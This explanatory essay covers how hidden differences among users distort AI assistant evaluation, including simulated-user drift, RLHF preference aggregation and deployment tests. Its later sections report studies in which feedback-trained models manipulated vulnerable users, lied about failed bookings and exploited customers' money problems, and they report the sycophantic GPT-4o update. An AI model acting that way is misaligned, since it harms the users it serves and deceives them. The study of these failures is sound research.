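Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Controllable User Simulation* that simulation avoids the cost and risk of live tests and can cover situations that are rare in old logs, such as a customer who forgets their passport number while booking a flight. Developers can also choose and vary the simulated users' hidden types, as Ozolcer and Bae did in their health-coach study. Varying the types can reveal problems that testing with only one would miss. In Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), *GAUGE*, the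 average success rate of a customer-service assistant fell from 0.47 with the default cooperative user to 0.27 with six varied personas, including an impatient customer and a sceptical negotiator.

A simulated test looks like a controlled experiment. The developer gives the same persona to two copies of the language model and pairs each copy with a different version of the assistant. This seems even better than a randomised trial because the same user receives both versions, so the developer can apparently observe the individual effects that Holland considered unobservable.

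### How identical users become different people

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that the two copies often stop being the same user. A persona prompt usually states a few traits, such as age and sex, and leaves out almost everything else that affects how someone responds. A real person has those other traits before the conversation begins, but a language model fills them in as it goes, using all the text so far, including what the assistant has written.

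In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, two health coaches talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The first discusses his exercise in technical terms, so the model simulating him may portray a serious athlete. The second uses general terms, and the model may portray someone less active. If the second coach gets better ratings, it may be more helpful, or its user may be easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated user "user drift".

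The model learned such associations from records of ordinary life, where athletes are more likely to have technical conversations about training. A simulated test can therefore reproduce the confounding in those records, even though the developer chose which assistant each simulated user talked to.

Let L be the traits stated in the prompt, x the unstated ones and a the version of the assistant. The average outcomes in a randomised trial and in a simulation are:

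trial: E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | L)

simulation: E[Y | a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | a, L)

The first factor, how a given kind of person responds, is the same in both lines. The second factor, the mix of people, is fixed in the trial but depends on a in the simulation.

Suppose the persona prompt in the two-type example omits the user's type (P or Q). When the assistant calls the tool, the model simulates a type P user 80% of the time, because people who receive search results have usually asked for current facts. When the assistant answers directly, the model simulates a type P user only 20% of the time. The tool then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and direct answers score 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. These are the same misleading scores as in the log with the search button, even though every persona received both actions.

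Lin and colleagues show that the apparent effect is the true effect plus a bias, which is the average of two shifts. Replacing the direct-answer population with the tool population raises the tool's score from 0.48 to 0.72, a shift of 0.24, and lowers the score of direct answers from 0.66 to 0.54, a shift of −0.12. The average of these shifts is 0.06, which accounts for the whole apparent effect. In other cases the bias could be negative and hide a real benefit.

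### Negative controls

Nobody can list all the unstated traits of a simulated user, so Lin and colleagues look for indirect signs of drift. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about traits the assistant could not have changed, such as race or citizenship, as negative controls. In a real randomised experiment, the answers would have the same distribution in both groups, apart from chance. The researchers ask each question in a separate branch of the conversation so one answer can't influence another.

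They measure the difference with the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | version 1, L) − P(z | version 2, L)|

Here z runs over the possible answers. If 60% of simulated users claim to be citizens after meeting one version and 45% after meeting the other, the TVD is 0.15.

The study covered six language models and three tests. In a survey test, the simulated user read a statement for or against making illegal immigration a priority and then gave an opinion. In the other two, an assistant discussed a book or a film with a positive or negative bias, and the user rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most models played 100 personas, initially defined only by age and sex, 30 times with each version of a test.

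Most models' answers to the control questions differed substantially between versions. The exceptions included GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, the two smallest and oldest models, which hardly shifted in the film test. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the text. The evidence is mixed, since Gemma-3-4B had a particularly large shift in the survey test.

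A TVD above zero doesn't prove drift, because random variation can only push it upwards. If simulated users were equally likely to answer yes or no to a question under both versions, 30 runs of each would still produce an average TVD of about 0.10. With five runs, the number used for Gemini 3 Flash, the average would be about 0.25.

A low TVD can also be misleading, because a negative control is useful only if it is related to the traits that drift. In the book test, some models' answers about demographics barely changed, even though their answers about whether they had heard of the book changed. In the two-type example, asking about citizenship would not reveal a shift between P and Q users if both types were equally likely to be citizens.

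### Specifying more traits

If drift comes from unstated traits, one remedy is to state more of them in the persona prompt. Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about further traits after the conversation. For each persona, they pick one set of answers at random from the runs with both versions and add it to the prompt used for both. They then repeat the experiment, adding two traits per round. Drawing equally from both versions keeps the personas from all getting the traits of one drifted population. In the two-type example, about half the personas would become explicitly type P and the rest type Q. Both actions would then correctly score 0.60, if the model kept to the stated type.

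In the survey test, the TVD eventually fell, and the apparent effect of the statements changed over the first few rounds, then settled. In the book and film tests, many models drifted clearly less after the repair, but GPT-OSS-20B drifted about as much as before.

Adding traits to the persona sometimes increased drift before reducing it. For several models in the survey test, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3, drift rose when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. It fell once they added religion, and fell further when they added questions about the topic itself, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. This matters in practice because many persona prompts contain the same generic traits that increased drift.

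Part of the later improvement may be an artefact, because more detailed personas can make answers more predictable and so reduce chance differences. If 95% of runs gave the same answer under both versions, 30 runs of each would produce an average TVD of about 0.04 instead of 0.10. The changes in the estimated effects are stronger evidence that drift had distorted the original results. But the study only compared simulated groups with each other, so it can't show whether the corrected effects match those on real people.

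#### Telling the model about the experiment

An earlier study did compare simulated effects with human ones. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play shoppers considering 40 grocery products at different prices. When they raised a product's price, the simulated shoppers also reported having paid more last time and gave higher prices for competing products. Simulated purchases first rose with price and then fell, whereas 991 human participants bought less as prices rose.

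Adding demographic details to the prompts helped but didn't solve the problem. Adding details about competing products created a new problem, because the model then used information that real shoppers often ignore. Gui and Toubia instead recommend explaining in the prompt how the experiment works. In an ordinary shop, a high price suggests that other prices are high too, but a price that an experimenter chose at random doesn't. Explaining the experiment improved the results for every model they tested.

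#### People without a preference

Stating a trait also doesn't guarantee it stays fixed. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing one trait of a simulated user, such as attitude to risk, also changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. When the prompt stated a definite colour preference, the choice probabilities shifted by more than 15 points in at most 3.6% of 477 test cases. When the prompt stated that the user had no preference, they shifted that much in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model.

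These shifts can distort the effect a researcher is trying to measure. In a simulated investment decision, adding irrelevant colour labels to the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points, even when the models' output correctly described the user as having no colour preference. The repair is therefore least reliable for indifferent people, and any realistic population includes some.

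### Traits taken from past conversations

To make simulators more realistic, some developers train them on logs of users talking to an old assistant. An automatic annotator reads each complete conversation and labels the user, for example as "easily frustrated". Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that the old assistant may have caused the frustration. A simulator trained on this label can then produce angry replies however well the new assistant performs.

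They illustrate the problem with an assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the logged conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the first item should succeed 80% of the time. But if the simulator labels users by whether they made a purchase, half of them are already assigned to buy and half to leave, so the new assistant scores 50%.

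Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend setting only traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience. Frustration can then develop or fade in response to the assistant. Developers can no longer guarantee an angry user in every test, but guaranteeing one makes the test unrealistic. A simulator can also update the user's mood at each turn, as long as it uses only what has happened so far.

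### Changing the model that plays the user

If the language model supplies the missing traits, different models may supply different ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the assistant.

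The researchers also recruited people in four countries to play the customers on 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the assistant's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%. The averages are close partly because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Regression to the mean probably explains some of this, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each.

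The results also differed between groups. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, and its last column gives the average gap between human and simulated success rates across difficulty levels:

| Group | Success with people | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
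| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but across all ages, the gap between the two American dialect groups was significant. Among people over 55, the assistant succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers, although the second group had only 22 members. A simulator that doesn't represent dialect would not reproduce this difference.

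Simulated customers also used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and their conversations with the assistant failed for different reasons. The researchers blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failed simulated conversations and 24.5% of the failed human ones. Real customers more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it, so developers who relied on simulated failures might fix the wrong problems.

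#### Scores and rankings

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most general-purpose models as simulated users, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, partly because they gave complete information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes. In a small test, a persona prompt written to correct these habits made some behaviours more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the error in predicted success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

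Relative comparisons between assistants may be more robust than absolute scores when the simulated user changes. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer and kept the assistant configurations, personas and tasks the same, the average success rate fell from 0.32 to 0.21. In a separate test of 25 assistant configurations, a language-model judge's ranking closely matched the ranking by actual task success with either simulator (correlations of 0.94 and 0.93). This suggests that the two simulators would rank assistants similarly, but the evidence is indirect because each correlation compares the judge with task success under only one simulator.

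The high correlations also depend on including both very weak and very strong assistants. When two assistants' success rates differed by less than 0.1, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for larger differences. The judge is therefore least reliable for choosing between similar versions, which companies often need to do.

### How well current checks detect bad simulators

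Developers can choose a simulator by how closely it resembles people, but the usual measures of resemblance miss some faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier sets of measures by damaging a simulator in ten ways. For example, they instructed simulated users to approve broken work, pursue a different goal or favour a particular assistant. Three of the sets detected five or six of the faults, and the fourth detected none. All four missed favouritism, which can directly change which assistant wins.

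The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults. This result was easier to achieve because they designed the set after finding the gaps in earlier sets and counted a fault as detected if any single measure fell reliably. In practice, the set also failed to filter out some faults. For example, when simulated users stopped too early, their conversations became closer to human length and some scores improved.

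They then compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI to create things such as websites and games. No simulator was best at all three tasks: ranking assistants, reproducing the behaviour of users as a group, and preserving each user's goals and character. The simulator that ranked nine assistants most accurately put 6 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, while the one with the most realistic group behaviour got 10 wrong. A simulator that behaves more like real users therefore doesn't necessarily rank assistants more accurately, although the reference ranking itself relied on a language model's interpretation of real users' reactions.

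Drift is hard to define in a long conversation. In one case, a real user who wanted a video channel chose alternate history as its topic, while the simulated version of that user chose internet mysteries. The simulation received perfect scores on two earlier measures, but the new measure recorded a major change of goal. However, the real user seems to have picked the topic from the assistant's suggestions, so the same person might have chosen differently with another assistant. To judge whether a trait has drifted, evaluators must decide which traits the assistant should be able to influence.

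### What a simulated test can establish

Simulated users can reveal some faults even if they aren't realistic. If an assistant cancels the wrong order after a clear request, the error is in the database whether a person or a simulator typed the request. Simulation is therefore useful for finding faults and for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old one. It can show how often real users would encounter a fault only if the simulated conversations resemble real ones in the relevant ways.

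Simulation can also test analysis methods, because the developer knows the right answer. A company could create equal numbers of explicit P and Q users, hide the labels from its analysts and check whether their method recovers both effects. Kausik and colleagues did something similar by hiding patients' diabetes status in a sepsis simulator. Success would show that the method can work under those conditions, while failure would be a good reason not to trust it on a real log.

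But the developer can't learn from the same simulation whether P and Q users exist, how common they are or how much the tool affects them. If the developer makes half the simulated users type Q, a finding that the tool harms half the population just repeats that assumption. If the developer doesn't specify the types, the language model supplies them, and the result depends on which model the developer chose and what the assistant says to it.

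Using several simulators can show whether a result depends on one model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators can't replace a test with people, since the simulators may share the same faults. They recommend using simulators to compare many assistants, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The results also depend on which people take part. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, testing only Standard American English speakers would have shown a success rate of 50.6% and missed the 39.4% rate among speakers of African American Vernacular English.

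## Ratings and preference votes from unlike users

Ratings from real people avoid the faults of simulated users, but raters still differ from one another. Some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and others compare two answers and vote for the better one. These votes form a log in which the answer is the action and the vote is the outcome. The voter's type is hidden because developers usually pool the votes anonymously. Only some users leave ratings, and a vote shows which answer someone prefers but not how much the difference matters to them.

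Suppose answer A is worth 1 point more than answer B to 60% of users and 5 points less to the other 40%. A wins the vote 60 to 40, but the mean effect of giving everyone A instead of B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 points. If A were only 1 point worse for the minority, the mean effect would be +0.2 but the votes would be the same, so collecting more votes wouldn't show which answer is better on average. The calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, which can't be tested with votes.

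*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' votes, it will mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

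### Preference learning as a voting rule

Developers use votes for training as well as evaluation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model that gives each answer a score, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) is the score of answer a. Two answers with equal scores each get half the votes, and an answer with a 1-point lead gets 73%. The model assumes that one set of scores describes everybody.

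When voters differ, the fitted scores don't generally rank answers by their mean value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes and every pair compared equally often, the scores rank answers by Borda count. This is a voting rule that orders options by their average share of the vote against the alternatives. We can see the difference by adding a third answer, C, which nobody likes best:

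| Answer | Value to 60% of users | Value to 40% of users | Mean value | Average vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −5 | −1.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.20 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, which makes it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to rank such an option first. Here it ranks B first, because everyone prefers B to C. B also has the highest mean value, but that match is luck, since Borda count ranks A above C even though A has a lower mean than C.

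The ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares. If A and B appear equally often and C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, A comes first. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) checked how often this could happen, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. The surveys weren't about AI answers, and the researchers had to estimate how strongly people felt from a model of how they choose.

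Voters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average share would fall to 0.40 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

### What votes can and cannot recover

Improving the fitting method can't solve the problem if the only data are anonymous votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons omit the hidden trait, no deterministic method can always rank answers by mean value, however many comparisons it uses. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to inconsistent voters, as long as their choice probabilities vary smoothly with the strength of their preferences.

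Inconsistent votes do carry some information about the strength of a preference. If every user followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the 60% would choose A over B only 73% of the time, while the 40% would choose B more than 99% of the time. A would then get 44% of the votes and lose, as it should. But if every preference were twice as strong, A would get 53% and win, even though its mean effect would be −2.8. The 40% would already choose B almost every time, so a larger loss would barely change their votes.

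Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently votes follow it. If each user votes once and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

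(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

With β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. The limit is then about 2.5, so the trained policy may deliver only 40% of the best average. Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the model close to its original version, as is usual. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a policy no permitted rival would beat on average, reaches the limit.

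These results also apply to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena has users choose between answers from two anonymous models, then fits a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a lower-ranked model could be several times more useful on average than the top-ranked one.

#### Linking votes to voters

Developers can learn more if they record which votes came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider an even split in votes between answers A and B. Half the raters may always prefer A and the other half always B. Or every rater may be unsure and vote differently each time, or may consider the answers equal and pick one only because the form requires it. Anonymous votes look the same in all three cases.

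Asking raters the same question twice separates lasting disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's votes. Suppose two different people disagree 50% of the time. If nobody changes their own vote, the disagreement is entirely between people, but if one person's two votes also differ 50% of the time, none of it is lasting. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and a rater who remembers the first vote may repeat it.

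Repeated votes still don't measure how strongly people prefer an option if each person always votes the same way. In the original example, repeated votes would reveal two groups of 60% and 40%, but the votes would be the same whether the minority lost 1 point or 5.

Shirali and colleagues show that developers can recover the ranking by mean value if voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and every type votes on every pair. The method uses only unanimous votes. Suppose three people from the larger group and two from the smaller one compare A with B. The odds of all five choosing A rather than all five choosing B are e^(3 × 1 − 2 × 5) = e^−7. The exponent is five times the mean effect of −1.4, so developers can calculate the mean from these odds.

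The five people would agree only about 2% of the time, so the method discards the other 98% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no method that trains the policy directly on such votes can use the discarded data and still be guaranteed to find the right answer. A developer who knows the types can instead fit a separate reward model for each type and average the scores.

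When raters' types are unknown, asking raters to rank more than two answers may help to identify them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, reports that pairwise votes can't identify these types and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

#### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest the more modest approach of training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They did not give the model the criterion used for each vote. The text explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness votes alone and 77% for the harmlessness votes alone, but only 53% for the combined data. This drop correctly indicated that the model lacked information relevant to the votes.

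The range also helped with safety. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The hidden trait here was the rating criterion rather than a type of user. The method can show a developer where voters disagree, but it can't guarantee that the estimated mean is correct.

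### Policies that infer a user's type

A policy may easily infer a user's type even when the evaluator's data doesn't record it. A language model's input includes the whole conversation, and training on feedback rewards whatever earns that user's approval. Suppose 2% of users approve when a chatbot encourages a harmful plan, and everyone else disapproves. Encouraging all users would lower the approval rate. But if the chatbot encourages only the 2%, and their approval rises by 50 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 1 point, which an A/B test would correctly measure as a small improvement in approval.

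Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by violence, theft or drug use. The vulnerable users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged these acts. The other users' descriptions implied that they were independent.

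When every user was vulnerable, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage harmful behaviour. When only 2% were, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't include the fact that the vulnerable users were gullible.

Standard tests did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Adding safety examples improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but not in every case. In a test where the chatbot booked travel, filtering stopped it from lying about failed bookings,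 but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking.

The study shows that feedback training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in practice. No real users took part. The researchers designed the vulnerable users and gave them recognisable descriptions. Real users' types may be harder to infer. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the owners' messages didn't reveal which businesses were weaker.

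#### Later evidence

Training on real feedback has produced milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models for Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, a heart that users can add to an answer. In an A/B test, the model that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline. But its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and too much weight on hearts led to answers that ended with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

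An offline score that predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the live results of ten earlier models, so it forecast reactions well, but not necessarily benefit to users. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, often in conversations about personal writing or companionship, so even a 28% increase in hearts is not direct evidence about the other 99.9% of messages.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Conversations that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs or decisions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This suggests that users sometimes approve of potentially harmful answers. However, the study didn't measure how the same users would have rated a better answer, and it doesn't show that the ratings taught Claude to behave this way.

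More recent models can also use a weakness that a customer discloses against them. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as company assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. Fourteen models followed the instruction, and 12 used the customer's distress or money problems as a reason to accept the company's option. One model told a customer who was short of money to take a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund.

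To isolate the effect of the weakness, the researchers compared each message with one that differed by a single sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across nine open models, the instruction raised the rate of exploitation 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money problems than for those without, and 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. But the models exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than knowledgeable ones. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the company's option. The models were following a prompt, so the study doesn't show that they would learn to target people from feedback.

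### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o received favourable feedback before launch, but the launch went badly and OpenAI withdrew the update. According to OpenAI, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The favourable offline evaluations included tests of the model's behaviour. Staff called the version that did best in the A/B test "HH", according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

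Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI says the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the newspaper's report, describes a warning from the team responsible for the model's tone that HH was too sycophantic. In both accounts, staff had doubts and managers gave more weight to the metrics.

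OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. It changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the flattery and began a full rollback the next day.

OpenAI's account doesn't break down the A/B results by user, so it can't show that hidden types caused the failure. Users may have enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The flattery may also have harmed most users in ways that ratings don't measure. Either could happen even if all users were alike. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint, describes the chatbot as becoming riskier for some people as OpenAI tried to make it appeal to more, which would fit an explanation based on hidden types.

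### Are averages good enough?

A developer might argue that a general-purpose assistant has to serve everyone, so an average over many raters is a reasonable guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this some support. They prove that votes rank answers by mean value if hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of each other. That condition might roughly hold for small differences in taste. It fails in the example with A and B, because users differ widely about A's value and not at all about B's.

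Shirali and colleagues also found that an ordinary reward model can do nearly as well as the method that uses unanimous votes. They simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and trained a reward model on their anonymous votes. It matched the true average preference in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for the unanimous-vote method. But when they trained the language model directly on these votes, without a reward model, it matched the average preference in only 67.4% of cases.

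Real votes provide better evidence. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analysed four datasets, including one in which 2,387 people compared language-model answers. They looked for cases where a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way, a pattern that would be especially damaging under one voting rule. None of the datasets showed this pattern. In two of them, about allocating kidneys and donated food, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered, not about which option was better.

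Yet in the language-model data, ordinary RLHF and even the policy with the highest average welfare left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person, but this lowered the average, mainly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. They estimated welfare from people's votes, so they couldn't detect harm that people fail to notice or even approve of, as the vulnerable users did in Williams and colleagues' study.

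The reply is therefore convincing for choices such as tone or length, where a poor match does little harm. It is much weaker when a few people could lose a great deal, and an average approval rate does not protect them if the model treats them differently.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT and that one default couldn't suit all of them. Personalised models could serve different types of user better, but they have to learn more about each one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that a model with detailed knowledge of someone's values and emotional vulnerabilities could also use that knowledge to manipulate them.

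## From an offline estimate to a deployment decision

An offline estimate describes the users in the log, but a launch affects whoever uses the system afterwards. In the two-type example, the tool and direct answers tie only because half the users are type Q. If q is the share of type Q users, the effect of always using the tool instead of always answering directly is:

effect = 0.3 × (1 − q) − 0.3 × q = 0.3 − 0.6q

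The effect is zero at q = 0.5, and the tool loses by 12 points at q = 0.7, although each action works exactly as well for each type as before.

The company might not notice from ordinary monitoring that the tool has become a bad choice. If the assistant answers everyone directly while the share of type Q users grows, its success rate rises from 60% to 64%, because type Q users do better with direct answers than type P users do.

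An analyst can reweight an old log to match a new mix of recorded traits, for example by giving phone users more weight if their share has grown. This corrects the estimate only if the mix of hidden types has stayed the same among phone users and among desktop users. Alves and colleagues test their personalised policies in a simulator that draws users from the same population as the log. They call this a best-case benchmark because it doesn't represent a launch in which the users or conditions have changed.

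### How many users a test needs

Even if the mix stays the same, a test can easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose a new policy lowers the success rate from 0.60 to 0.30 among 2% of users and changes nothing for the others. The average falls by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, to 0.594. The standard formula for the number of users in each arm of an A/B test is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

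Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates under the old and new policies. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

- If nobody recorded the group, n = 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.241) / 0.006², or about 105,000 users per arm.
- If the company recorded the group, it can compare only those users: n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.30², or about 40 group members per arm. Since they make up 2% of users, the test needs about 2,000 users per arm.

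Recording who belongs to the group helps more as the group gets smaller. Halving the group's share of users doubles the number of users needed if membership is recorded, but quadruples it if the analyst has only the average.

Even with recorded traits, a company rarely knows in advance which group to examine, so it may need to test many groups, which requires more users. If it tests 20 groups and divides the 5% false-alarm rate among them, 3.02 replaces 1.96 in the formula and the test needs about 3,700 users per arm, still far fewer than 105,000.

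A bigger test doesn't help if the policy benefits everyone else. If the other 98% of users gained one point each, the average would rise by about 0.4 points, and more data would only make the company more confident that the new policy was an improvement.

### Four rules for the same decision

Suppose the company has to retire the search button, perhaps because the assistant is moving to a voice interface. The company must choose between always answering directly and always using the tool. It has the log from the button and data from a large randomised experiment that recorded users' types. The table compares four rules it could use to choose.

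| Rule | Always direct | Always tool | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average success | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |
| Highest success for the worse-served type | 0.50 | 0.40 | direct |
| No more than 25% of users possibly harmed by the change | up to 23% | up to 26% | direct |
| Highest lower bound from the log alone, with Γ = 4 | 0.41 | 0.45 | tool |

The average rule produces the most successes for the current mix of users, regardless of which types of user get them. It doesn't protect a type that does worse under the chosen policy, and the policy it selects can change when the mix changes.

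The worst-group rule protects whichever recorded type the system serves worst. It also gives some protection if the mix of the two types changes, since the average for "always direct" can't fall below 0.50 whatever the new mix is. But the rule sometimes selects a policy with a lower average. If the tool succeeded 95% of the time for type P, its average would be 0.675, and the rule would still select direct answers.

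The cap on harm protects individuals who would lose an answer that works for them now, even if they belong to no recorded group. Half the users pressed the button, and up to 46% of that half could go from success to failure if the assistant always answered directly, which gives the table's figure of 23% of all users. Kallus's bounds are often wide, so a cap can block a harmless improvement. For example, a change that raises success from 50% to 60% might harm nobody, but the averages alone can't rule out harm to as many as 40% of users.

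The lower bound is meant for a company that has a confounded log and no experiment. It protects against launching a policy because of an inflated score, but it doesn't protect any particular group. Here the bound favors the tool only because the tool scored higher in the misleading log. The bound also depends on the assumed Γ.

#### Can a small group veto a general benefit?

Critics of worst-group rules object that a few people can block a change that helps almost everyone. Suppose a new policy raises the success rate by 5 percentage points for 98% of users and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.30 for the other 2%. Among 1,000 users, the large group would have 49 more successes and the small group 6 fewer, but a worst-group rule would not allow the change.

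But this objection applies only to a launch for everyone. If the company can recognise the 20 users in the small group, it can leave them on the old policy and launch the new one for the rest, which keeps all 49 extra successes and avoids the 6 losses. The objection is much stronger when the company can't recognise these users, for example because it learned users' types from a survey during the test and doesn't have that information for later users. The company then has to decide how many gains justify a loss.

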